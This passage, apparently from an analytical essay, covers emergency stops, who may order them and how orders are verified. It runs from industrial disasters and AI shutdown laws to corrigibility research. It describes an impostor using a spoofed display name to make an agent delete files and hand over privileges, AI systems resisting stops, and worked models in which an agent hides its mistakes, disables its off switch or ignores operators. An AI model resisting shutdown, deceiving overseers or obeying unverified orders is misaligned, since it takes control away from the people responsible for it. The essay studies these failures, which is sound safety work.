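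It then changed the procedures to require operators to trip the reactor by hand whenever they had a positive indication that the automatic system was signaling a trip, without first evaluating the whole plant. The NRC's staff accepted that acting on the alarm alone would cause some needless trips, and judged that these would be about as frequent as trips caused by failures of the trip system.

The company proposed that operators confirm the alarm on a second panel, which would take a few seconds. NRC staff looked at that panel and saw that at least ten of its indicators appeared to have burned-out bulbs. The staff would not accept the procedure until the company showed that the indicators were reliable. The extra confirmation gave the stop another way to fail, as an extra layer does in a software gate.

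The backup steps were also hard to remember. The revised procedure gave seven steps for tripping the reactor by hand if the automatic trip failed. Of five sampled test papers from staff who had just been trained on the steps, only one listed all seven correctly. Such errors are a practical reason to make the first action simple and dependable. On 22 February, an operator had pulled the handle off the trip switch and had to put it back before using the switch.

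The NRC also imposed requirements on other plants, which NRC's *Issue 75* lists. Plants with reactors of Salem's type had to connect the automatic signal to the shunt coil as well, and plants had to test the different trip mechanisms independently. The NRC had removed a check from the stop at Salem, but it strengthened the check on restarting by requiring plants to analyse any unplanned shutdown before deciding that it was safe to restart.

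Salem is better evidence for a separate manual route than for giving operators less time to deliberate. According to the NRC's analysis, a manual trip within 30 seconds would have been soon enough even at full power. But without the shunt coils, the operators' first attempt would probably have failed too, and they would have had to go through the backup steps.

### What designers settle in advance

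ISO makes the designer responsible for assessing whether stopping a machine is safe. After someone presses the button, hazardous movements must stop in an appropriate manner, without creating new hazards or requiring further action from anyone. To achieve this, the designer may have to choose a rate of deceleration, a stop category and a shutdown sequence.

Some equipment may need to stay on during an emergency stop. An electrically operated magnetic chuck, for instance, grips a metal part while a machine works on it. If the stop cut power to the chuck while the part was still spinning, the part could fly off.

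The designer also decides how much each button stops. By default, a button stops the whole machine, but ISO allows it to cover a smaller or larger area, for example where stopping all the linked machinery would create hazards or needlessly disrupt production. The designer must consider what a person at the button can see, hear or smell, as well as any hazards nearby. Each button's area must be clearly identifiable.

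For the refund agent, the shop would decide beforehand whether the button stops one copy or all ten, and how to repair a half-written record. The operator would then only need to see that the refunds were wrong. The shop would in effect do the merits check once, without time pressure, and could test the result before an emergency.

This works only if designers can foresee the situations in which someone will press the button. A conveyor has few such situations. An agent with a dozen tools could be in the middle of almost any task, and its designers may be unable to guarantee that every stop will be harmless. They could still limit the damage by restricting what the agent can leave half-finished.

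### Where an emergency stop does not help

ISO exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, as well as hand-held and hand-operated machines. ANSI's *ISO 13850*, a summary from the American National Standards Institute, mentions burns and electric shock among the hazards that switching a machine off may not remove. A hot plate, for example, can still burn someone after it loses power. Similarly, stopping the refund agent cannot recall an email it has already sent.

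Designers may not use an emergency stop as a substitute for guards and other safety measures. It depends on someone noticing the danger and acting in time, and Perez describes a case in which no one did. Early on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt caught and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

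Being able to stop the agent easily is a poor reason to remove the safety gate on its refunds, because the gate can block a $5,000 refund at three in the morning, when no operator is watching.

### Machinery law in the European Union

EU law makes emergency stops compulsory on most machines. Machinery that reaches the EU market before 20 January 2027 must comply with the Machinery Directive of 2006, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Under the directive, as under the ISO standard, releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine, only permit a restart.

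From that date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) applies instead, although some of its provisions took effect earlier, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. The regulation's essential safety requirements list the emergency stop separately from normal and operational stops.

The regulation expressly covers software safety components. A software gate could fall under these rules if it is sold separately to perform a safety function on robots and its failure would endanger people. The regulation would normally cover a warehouse robot as machinery, but not a robot built specially for research and used temporarily in a laboratory. The refund agent is not machinery under the regulation because it has no moving parts, so the shop is not obliged to give it an emergency stop.

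## Who may order a stop, and how the order is verified

Any member of the public can reach the stop button on a station escalator, unlike a factory's emergency stop. People who misuse it may face legal penalties afterwards. Perez notes, for example, that London's railway byelaws set a fine for activating an emergency system "without reasonable cause".

The shop could let anyone order a stop, as anyone can stop an escalator, or it could check who sent the order. Railways, oil companies and launch sites have had to make the same choice.

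### Buttons that anyone may press

Allowing everyone to order a stop doesn't ensure that someone will. In February 2026, a man was trapped on an escalator at Davis station. Two of the riders who passed him pulled at him briefly and moved on, but neither used the stop button. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. In July the same escalator trapped a second rider, and someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents can't prove that the campaign worked, but permission to press the button does little for riders who have never noticed it.

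Washington's transit authority once avoided publicizing the stop buttons on its escalators, fearing that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

The fear of pranks was reasonable. Greater Anglia, which runs trains in eastern England, counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018. They caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each, even though an alarm pulled between stations on current British carriages only alerts the driver. Fines may deter some people, but Perez points out that when everyone present can stop a machine, it may be impossible to tell who did.

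Older railways let only their staff order a stop, but gave that power to many of them. The Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898 required engine drivers, guards, gatekeepers and others to carry detonators, small charges clipped to the rail that exploded under a train's wheels. A driver who heard one had to stop, whoever had placed it and for whatever reason. Carrying a detonator was in effect the authority check, and the driver stopped without a merits check.

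### What it costs to wait for permission

On the night of 6 July 1988, an explosion started a fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, sent their oil ashore through the same pipeline. While they kept pumping, the pressure in the line pushed oil back through Piper's broken pipework into the fire. Their managers knew about the fire but kept producing while they sought authority to stop from their superiors ashore. Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, criticized the delay.

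The disaster killed 167 people. It is uncertain how many of them an earlier stop would have saved, because a high-pressure gas pipeline from Tartan burst about twenty minutes after the first explosion, too soon for anyone to have emptied it.

The managers offshore already had the controls. Anyone answering a call for permission would have been further from the fire, and would have had to decide whether it justified the cost of a shutdown. The call was therefore a check on the merits of a shutdown, although it looked like a check on authority.

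On 3 June 1998, a wheel rim broke on a high-speed train travelling at about 200 km/h near Eschede in northern Germany, and a piece of metal came up through the floor of a carriage. A passenger could have pulled an emergency brake, but like many people he looked for someone in charge. He went to the conductor, who wanted to inspect the damage before stopping the train, as the railway's rules required. The train derailed about six kilometres after the rim broke, less than two minutes at that speed, and 101 people died.

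The conductor had reason to be cautious, since an emergency stop from 200 km/h can throw standing passengers to the floor, and passengers do report harmless noises as emergencies. But there was too little time for an inspection, and its result could hardly have justified continuing at full speed.

California has tried to make it easier for refinery workers who see a hazard to get the process shut down. US federal law assigns the emergency shutdown of a chemical process to "qualified operators". Other workers have only the right to refuse work that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them, which does not stop the plant. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California wrote a stronger rule for refineries, which took effect in 2017. Employers must now give every employee the authority to recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a process safety hazard.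 The qualified operator in charge of the unit may order the shutdown without asking anyone.

Under the rule, the operator still judges whether a stop is warranted and may reject the recommendation. This is sensible in a refinery, where an abrupt stop can itself release gas, and the operator is trained and close by. But trained people sometimes misjudge, as they did at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014. Operators there blamed high-pressure alarms on a familiar problem with condensation in the pipes, when the actual cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers.

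The shop could let more people order a stop than a refinery does. If a night clerk is the first to notice the wrong refunds, the clerk shouldn't have to wake an operator and persuade them to act. Suppose that letting the clerk stop the agent prevents thirty minutes of wrong refunds once a year. At $450 a minute, that saves $13,500. The clerk would have to order a great many needless stops to cost the shop that much, because each one only delays some customers' money.

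### Orders that nobody authenticated

In August 2023 attackers used a radio to halt more than twenty trains in north-western Poland. Polish trains have a "radio-stop" function, which applies the brakes when the train's radio receives a particular sequence of three tones. It lets railway staff who see a danger stop every train within range at once. The receiver checks only that the tones are correct, and the tones and frequencies were public knowledge, so anyone with a suitable transmitter could send them.

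The attack caused delays but no injuries, because a train standing on a protected track is usually in a safe state. The best argument for leaving a stop function unauthenticated is that a forged order causes a delay, whereas a check might block a real order. This argument is weaker when an attacker can repeat the order all day, or when the railway is carrying supplies to a neighbouring country at war.

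American freight trains have a similar weakness. A device on the last carriage can apply the brakes when the locomotive sends a radio command. In July 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that an attacker could forge this command, causing the train to stop suddenly or its brakes to fail. The messages carry a checksum, a number calculated from the contents that reveals errors in transmission. But anyone who knows the formula can calculate a correct checksum for a forged message. A digital signature also reveals errors, and only someone with the secret key can produce it.

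A researcher had reported this flaw in 2012. The railways planned to begin replacing the equipment in 2026, which suggests how hard it is to add authentication once thousands of devices are in use. A software company can update its agents faster, but may have to do so across many customers' systems.

AI agents have accepted forged stop orders too. Perez cites a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study by Shapira and colleagues. A stranger changed his display name to match an agent owner's and gave the agent instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges to him. It had inferred who he was mainly from the name and the tone of the conversation, and didn't check further.

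Of the impostor's three requests, only the shutdown was a stop command. The other two, deleting files and handing over privileges, were ordinary actions with lasting effects, and they did more damage than an outage would have. If the stop channel could only have stopped the agent, and the other two requests had needed a signature, the impostor could have done little more than interrupt the agent's work.

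### How rockets combine security with reliability

If a rocket veers towards a town, a safety officer must be able to shut down its engines or break it up. A missed stop could kill people on the ground, and a forged order would destroy a healthy rocket. In the traditional American system, the order takes effect in four steps.

1. Before the launch, safety analysts draw limits around the planned route and write rules for when the officer must act.
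2. During the flight, the officer compares the rocket's tracked position with those limits.
3. If the rules call for termination, the officer sends one command to arm the system and another to trigger it. The receivers on the rocket respond only to the correct code, which newer systems encrypt.
4. Two separate receivers listen for the commands, and either one can end the flight.

American rules require a reliability of at least 0.999, with 95% confidence. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need 2,995 successful trials in a row, because a system that was 99.9% reliable would have about a 5% chance of passing that many. Nobody tests a system of explosives that many times, so engineers rely on duplicated parts, tests of individual components and analysis.

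A second receiver makes the stop more dependable because either receiver can trigger it alone. If each works 99% of the time and they fail independently, both will fail only once in 10,000 attempts. The software gate described earlier, by contrast, needs all four of its layers to confirm the order. Without authentication, a second receiver would also give a forger a second target, but each receiver checks the code, so adding one doesn't make the stop much easier to forge.

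The receivers could still fail together, for instance if technicians loaded the wrong code into both, so launch teams test the command link beforehand. Many newer rockets carry a computer that applies the termination rules itself. This leaves no radio order to forge, but the decision to terminate then depends entirely on the rules and the tracking data.

The safety officer makes a judgment, but analysts have settled most of it before launch. The receiver on the rocket carries out the command without calculating whether the rocket might recover or waiting for anyone else to agree.

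### What an authority check can do that a merits check cannot

Checking whether a stop is justified requires knowing what is happening, and reliable information is scarce in an emergency. The conductor at Eschede had to walk through the train to get it. Checking whether someone has the authority to order a stop requires only a list of authorized people and a way to recognize them, both of which the organization can prepare before an emergency. The authority check then takes the same fraction of a second however confusing the emergency is, and the organization can test it in advance with a genuine order and a forged one.

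An authority check also protects against a convincing lie. If an attacker invented an obstruction on the line to stop a train, a gate that evaluated only the reason would accept the order, and a better story would make that more likely. But a better story wouldn't help the attacker produce the operator's signature. The agent in *Agents of Chaos* had no signature to check, so it relied on the sender's name and tone, which the stranger could choose.

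The check also records who gave the order, which makes it practical to penalize misuse afterwards. This is difficult on a crowded escalator. But the shop should use the record carefully, because operators who expect a reprimand for every needless stop will hesitate when they need to order one.

Perez argues that the gate must verify both the sender's identity and their authority to order the particular intervention. A clerk, for example, might be allowed to stop one refund agent but not all of the company's software. The signed order should therefore specify which agent it covers. It should also include the time the sender issued it, because otherwise an attacker could record a genuine order on Monday and replay it on Friday. The Polish radio-stop has no defence against this attack, because its tones are always the same.

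An authority check does not establish whether a stop is wise. It will pass orders from an honest operator who has misread the accounts, an angry employee misusing a valid key, and a thief using a stolen one. A merits check might catch some of these orders, but it would also delay or refuse some that were right.

An authority check can also do harm if it breaks or if too few people are on the list. The shop should still be able to stop the agent if a password is lost. A physical switch in a locked room would provide a second way to do so, with the room key as the authority check.

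### What was missing in 1,213 AI incidents

Perez tried to measure how often harmful AI systems keep running because nobody has the power to stop them. Perez used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. After setting aside 80 incidents to develop the method, Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. For each incident, the models recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez settled their disagreements under a fixed procedure and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

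In 972 of the cases, about 80%, there was no stop, including those in which a company withdrew its system only after the harm was complete. In the other 241, the stop usually came from an institution.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company or other private organization | 76 |
| A government agency | 58 |
| A court | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cutoff in the system itself | 32 |

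In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, a stop was available but nobody used it, as at Davis station. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez classified 506 as lacking the legal or institutional authority and 126 as lacking the technology. One example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but no institution had a clear role in suspending it.

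The pattern reverses for systems that act on their own. Only 35 of the 632 incidents involved such systems, and in 30 of those the missing element was technology. Most of the 30 concerned vehicles and robots, and six concerned software agents, so the study provides little direct evidence about systems like the refund agent. Across all 632 incidents, Perez found two cases of a system resisting a stop. In 2022 a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting the same political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

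The database collects things that went wrong, so a stop that prevented harm is less likely to enter it. The 80% figure is therefore not the failure rate of stop orders. The classifications are also debatable. In about 80% of incidents the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed the classifications of five.

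One coding rule strongly affects the main result. Perez counted deepfakes and similar material spread through online platforms as cases of missing legal authority, although there is no reliable way to screen for them either. A reader who thinks the lack of screening matters more would move many of those cases to the technical column.

The study also doesn't record whether a gate refused a stop order. It supports the narrower point that many organizations never decided who could order a stop. Without that decision, an authority check has no list of people to consult.

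### Laws that set conditions on stopping

A law can work like a gate when it specifies who may order a stop and what must be true first. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of the seven apply to an AI system in operation, while others provide for suspending a service or revoking a customer's licence to use the system. The table gives the conditions in the three laws that apply to systems in operation and, for comparison, in Chinese rules that apply to services.

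| Law | Who may order or must carry out a stop | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The company using a high-risk system must suspend its own use | It has reason to think the system presents a risk |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency may require one | Imminent harm to life or body; the recipient may refuse for good cause |
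| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers must act, and state agencies may require suspension | A serious incident |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI services | Regulators may order a service suspended | The provider refuses to correct a violation, or the circumstances are serious |

The Korean exception for "good cause" lets the recipient of an urgent order judge whether it is justified. A company that doubted the danger could dispute the order while the system kept running.

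Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, which covers stop buttons, comes closer to a factory's emergency stop. It requires no approval from a second person, and the Act's preamble leaves the human overseer to decide "if, when and how to intervene". Public authorities may not use the button and instead work through slower procedures, which may give a company up to fifteen working days to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. The article does not yet apply to the uses listed in Annex III.

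The article's words "in a safe state" are better read as meaning that pressing the button should start an orderly shutdown, with a deadline. Designers could misread them and make the button wait until the system reported that it was safe to stop, like the interlock with the stale flag.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down promptly. It would also have required a developer carrying out a shutdown to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. That concern was legitimate, since a hospital or power company might depend on the model, but the middle of a shutdown is the worst time to weigh whether to proceed. A developer could have studied those dependencies beforehand.

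The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), now before Congress, would require certain companies to maintain the ability to shut down their AI systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security would consider the risk to infrastructure when writing the rules for that ability, before any emergency.

The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The shop would not fall under the bill just by using a covered model, since it doesn't sell access to the model.

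Before ordering a stop, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Other kinds, such as a system interfering with a lawful shutdown order or hiding its actions from a monitor, need not have caused harm. The Secretary could therefore sometimes act before a disaster, but not on a credible warning alone.

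Requiring consultation is less restrictive than requiring approval, because neither of the other officials could veto the order. Consultation still takes time, though, and the bill sets no deadline for it and makes no exception if one of the officials cannot be reached. The bill also doesn't specify how a company should verify that an order is genuine, which would matter to an engineer who received one by telephone at night.

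The bill would favour speed by requiring a company to stop its system before contesting the Secretary's order. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and defying it could cost up to $20 million a day.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill might not have covered that incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes structured testing and covers only systems offered to others, while the break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January, after which its sponsors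 would have to reintroduce it.

There is a case for giving officials this power even if companies can already stop their own systems. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND argues that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch because a shutdown is costly and helps their competitors. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, points out that whoever decides on a shutdown may not have all the information. This is also true of officials, who usually know less about the system than its developer does.

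On 18 September 2026, after the veto, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order intended to advance the creation of an AI kill switch. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) cites the order and three bills in Congress, including Lieu's, as recent proposals to require such switches. A governor's order mainly directs state agencies, so a new duty on private developers would probably need legislation.

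Anyone with the legal power to order a stop must still find the person who can carry it out. Feldgoise and colleagues observe that a switch may belong to someone other than the AI system's developer or owner. For example, a cloud company may control the servers and a network operator the connections. Officials would need to know where the incident was coming from, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, and whom to call. Some of these questions are about merits, but officials could answer many of them in advance by keeping a list of switches and their owners.

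### The order that took two models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It reportedly had 90 minutes to comply.

The government pointed to a method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. But it complied first and argued afterwards. Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the bypass, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. If the company had insisted on resolving the dispute before complying, the models would have stayed online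 in the meantime, whichever side was right.

Anthropic could confirm that the Commerce Department had sent the order, but could not easily check whether the department had the authority to send it, which no signature can prove. According to Perez, the government never published the order, which cited national-security powers without stating its exact legal basis. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a law to set out the process.

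## Whether an agent should judge the stop orders it receives

An AI agent could disagree with a stop order, as Anthropic disagreed with the Commerce Department's. It can compare the order with what it knows about the task and judge whether stopping is wise. The shop could therefore have the refund agent itself check the merits of stop orders.

Letting the agent judge a stop order would be quicker than finding a colleague to approve it. The agent may also know things the operator doesn't, for example that the warehouse has logged all the returned parcels. But the agent's poor judgement may have caused the mistakes the order is meant to correct. Researchers have studied this problem since at least 2015, mostly with simple mathematical models of an agent, a person and an off switch.

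### What a correctable agent has to do

Most of these models describe an agent by its utility function, which gives every outcome a score. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average score of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Staying on is useful for almost any goal, because the agent usually scores less if someone stops it. It can therefore resist a stop without having a survival instinct.

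Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four conditions for a corrigible agent:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a stop button, if they break, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates other agents.

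Obeying stop orders satisfies only some of these conditions. If the refund agent always stopped when the operator asked, but disguised the wrong refunds so that she would never ask, it would break the second condition.

Soares and colleagues then looked for a utility function that would make an agent stop when someone pressed a button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. The obvious approach is to award points for shutting down on order, but the agent's incentives depend on the size of the award. Suppose the refund agent expects 100 points from its work if nobody stops it, and the chance of a stop order is 50%. It could give up 5 points' worth of work to either hide its mistakes, which would cut the chance of an order to 10%, or misbehave conspicuously, which would raise it to 90%. The table shows the agent's expected score for awards of three sizes.

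| Award for shutting down on order | Behave normally | Hide mistakes | Misbehave conspicuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70 | 89.5 | 45.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 105.5 | 189.5 |

With an award of 40, the agent does best by hiding its mistakes, and with 200, by provoking the operator into stopping it. It behaves normally only when the award roughly matches what it would have earned by working. These figures are invented, but Soares and colleagues proved that awards that are too low or too high create such incentives in general.

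The value of the agent's work changes as it goes along, so the award would have to change too. A method called utility indifference does this by giving the agent, on shutdown, exactly the score it expected from carrying on. The agent then has no reason to give anything up to lower its chance of being stopped, but Soares and colleagues found two faults. One is that the agent won't make even a small sacrifice to ensure that the machines or programs it sets up also obey stop orders. The shop's refund agent, for example, wouldn't spend even a second connecting a helper program to the stop button.

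The agent may also arrange to be stopped whenever things go badly. In one example, a coin toss is worth 10 points to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that just watches expects 5 points. If it instead builds an arm that presses its stop button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. Carrying on is then always worth 10 points, so the compensation for being stopped rises to 10 as well.

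Penalties for deception don't solve the problem either, because the agent still gains by finding a kind of deception they don't cover. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no reason to look for one, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to build it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that tries to maximize a person's utility but is unsure what she wants, so it treats her decision to switch it off as information. The agent can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while she decides whether to let it continue.

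Let U be the value of the plan to the person, where switching off is worth 0. An agent that decides alone will act if the plan's expected value, E[U], is positive and switch itself off if it is negative, so deciding alone is worth max(E[U], 0). If the agent waits for someone who knows U and always chooses correctly, she allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than the value of deciding alone and is greater whenever the plan could turn out either good or bad.

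Suppose the refund agent is about to process a large batch. The batch has a 70% chance of being sound, which would be worth +10 to the shop, and a 30% chance of resting on a misread policy, which would be worth −20.

- Deciding alone, the agent goes ahead, and the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- If it waits for a perfect judge, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

If the operator chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the batch is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e, or 7 − 13e. This is more than 1, the value of acting without waiting, as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46%. Even if she is wrong 30% of the time, waiting is worth 3.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake, which would make her mistakes less harmful.

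The whole gain comes from stops the agent would have rejected on its own estimate. Before the order arrives, it expects +1 from going ahead, so it favours going ahead every time. If it obeyed only the stops that agreed with this estimate, it would obey none, and the shop would gain nothing from what the operator knows.

A more careful agent would revise its estimate when it received the order. If the operator errs 10% of the time, her order to stop raises the probability of a bad batch from 30% to about 79%. The expected value of continuing then falls to about −14, so the agent agrees that it should stop. In this model, an agent that reasons perfectly obeys every stop order from a reasonably competent operator, so asking it to judge her orders adds nothing. Its judgement changes the outcome only if it knows something she doesn't or if it is wrong.

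A confident agent is especially likely to be wrong in a harmful way. Suppose the misread policy that makes the stop necessary also makes the refund agent 98% sure that the batch is sound. By its own calculation, deciding alone is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.2e, so it will wait only if it thinks the operator errs less than about 4% of the time. If she errs 10% of the time and the true chance of a sound batch is still 70%, the agent will ignore her, even though waiting would be worth 5.7 to the shop and deciding alone only 1.

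Making an agent as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent with too much uncertainty defers readily but is bad at choosing what to propose, and it does worse when it has more options. They recommend matching the agent's uncertainty to how much it really knows, which is difficult when nobody has noticed that it misread the policy. They also note that in their game the agent can learn what the person wants only from her decision. An agent with another source of information might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide whether to continue.

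"The Off-Switch Game" gives one clear case for disregarding the human: a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch. This is a good reason to check orders, but it is enough to check whether the person has the authority to give them. The car only has to recognize that its passenger is a toddler, not judge whether this particular press of the button was wise.

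### What blind obedience costs, and what a wrong model costs

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied orders of all kinds in *Should Robots be Obedient?* They compared a robot that always obeys with one that infers what a person wants from her past orders and then does what it thinks is best for her. If the second robot has a correct model of her and makes the best use of what it learns, it never does worse on average than the obedient robot. It does better unless she always gives the best possible order, but only by sometimes disobeying. In their simulations, the second robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the optimal orders.

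This would be a good argument for letting the refund agent refuse mistaken stops if the agent had a correct model of what the shop wanted, but the results change when the model is wrong. A robot disobeys too often if its model leaves out something the person cares about, and obeys more if its model includes irrelevant extras. It will never follow an order, even its first, if nothing in its model could make that order the best choice. Suppose the refund agent's model covered speed and customer satisfaction but not fraud. Halting refunds would look bad on both measures, so the agent would dismiss the operator's order as an error.

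Milli and colleagues suggest a way to catch some of these failures. A robot that acts on whichever preferences best explain its orders so far should almost always obey the first order. If it finds a reason to disobey that early, its model is probably missing something, and it should go back to obeying. They think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

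Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, raises a similar objection about shutdown in particular. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which is the general framework behind the off-switch game, an agent learns a person's goals from her behaviour. Carey constructed scenarios in which programmers' errors in the reward function removed the agent's incentive to follow shutdown commands. A safer system would rely on fewer things being right, for example one small, verified module instead of all the agent's initial beliefs. The shop could build such a module by putting a signature check in front of a switch that cancels the agent's credentials.

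In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers an agent that is certain of both its goal and its competence. Such an agent would see a human override only as a threat to its goal, never as a correction. Even an agent devoted to human welfare, which would have no reason to kill people, might try to ensure that the few people who could override it never did. Clark acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common such agents are, and accepts that an agent with real doubts about its goal would prefer to defer to people, provided they choose well enough.

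Even a well-meaning agent with a correct model may avoid shutdown if it and the operator see different things. Garber and colleagues proved this in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), a version of the game in which each side has private information. Suppose half of all batches are sound and half are bad, with the same values as before. The agent can use the warehouse records to tell which are which, but the operator can't, so she expects −5 from each batch and stops them all. The shop gets 0 if the agent always waits for her, but an average of 5 per batch if it drops the bad batches and processes the sound ones without asking.

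Because the agent would propose only sound batches, the operator could learn to approve whatever it proposed, and her approval would then no longer be a check. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) notes that Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the operator more information made the agent less willing to wait, because the agent's decision to wait also gives her information.

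This is the best reason to want the agent's opinion on a stop order, but it is a weaker reason to give the agent a veto, because the agent could show the operator the warehouse records instead.

### Thornley's theorem and Thorstad's reply

The philosopher Elliott Thornley's first theorem in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) is that an agent will try to prevent its stop button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen otherwise. He also argued that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

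The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. It assumes that the agent plans by predicting its own later choices and always prefers a higher chance of a better result. It also assumes that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this leaves out the effect of being asked to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but prefers to drop it once told to. An agent's preference can change in the same way. A request to stop is evidence that continuing may end badly, so the agent should revise its expectations. If the agent also cares about people's wishes, it will prefer honouring the request to defying it.

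Thorstad also argues that the right shutdown behaviour depends on the circumstances. He therefore asks only that an agent stop on request in specified circumstances, and not try to prevent such requests. He drops the usual rule that an agent must never cause its own shutdown, because an agent whose actions were leading to a catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to stop it.

He is right that one rule won't suit every system, as the refund agent and the overnight alarm agent suggest. But somebody has to decide which circumstances count. Designers who decide in advance can test their choice and have a gate apply it, whereas an agent that decides when the order arrives relies on the same beliefs that may have caused the problem. An agent learns from a request only if it understands what requests mean, and Carey's scenarios show how a programming error can prevent that understanding.

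Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that shutdown problems make an existential catastrophe likely, arguing that it needs much more support. The shop's concern needs less support, because an agent that ignores one order in fifty is a worry even if it would never endanger humanity.

Thorstad also objects that strict solutions make agents less useful. Cullen and colleagues (2026), for example, train agents to be neutral about how long they run, so that they have no reason to prolong their own operation. Thorstad tests the idea on a simple grid game in which the agent collects coins. The game ends after two moves unless the agent uses a move to reach a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect more coins, but the neutral agent presses it only about half the time, however many coins the extra moves would bring. A refund agent trained this way might let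 its login expire while a hundred customers are still waiting.

That is a real drawback, but it comes from making the agent indifferent to how long it runs, which affects its work even when nobody wants it to stop. A rule that applies only after an authorized person orders a stop does not affect the agent's work before then.

### Putting the stop order above the task

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose that the agent not weigh a stop order against its task. Suppose the refund agent did weigh them, with a bonus of 1,000 points for complying with a stop order and 10 points for each refund. It would comply with 50 refunds waiting, but with 101 waiting, the refunds would be worth 1,010 points and it would score higher by ignoring the order. With a larger bonus, it would still ignore the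 order once the queue was long enough. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because every option that earned it would have the same infinite score, and the agent couldn't choose between ordinary tasks.

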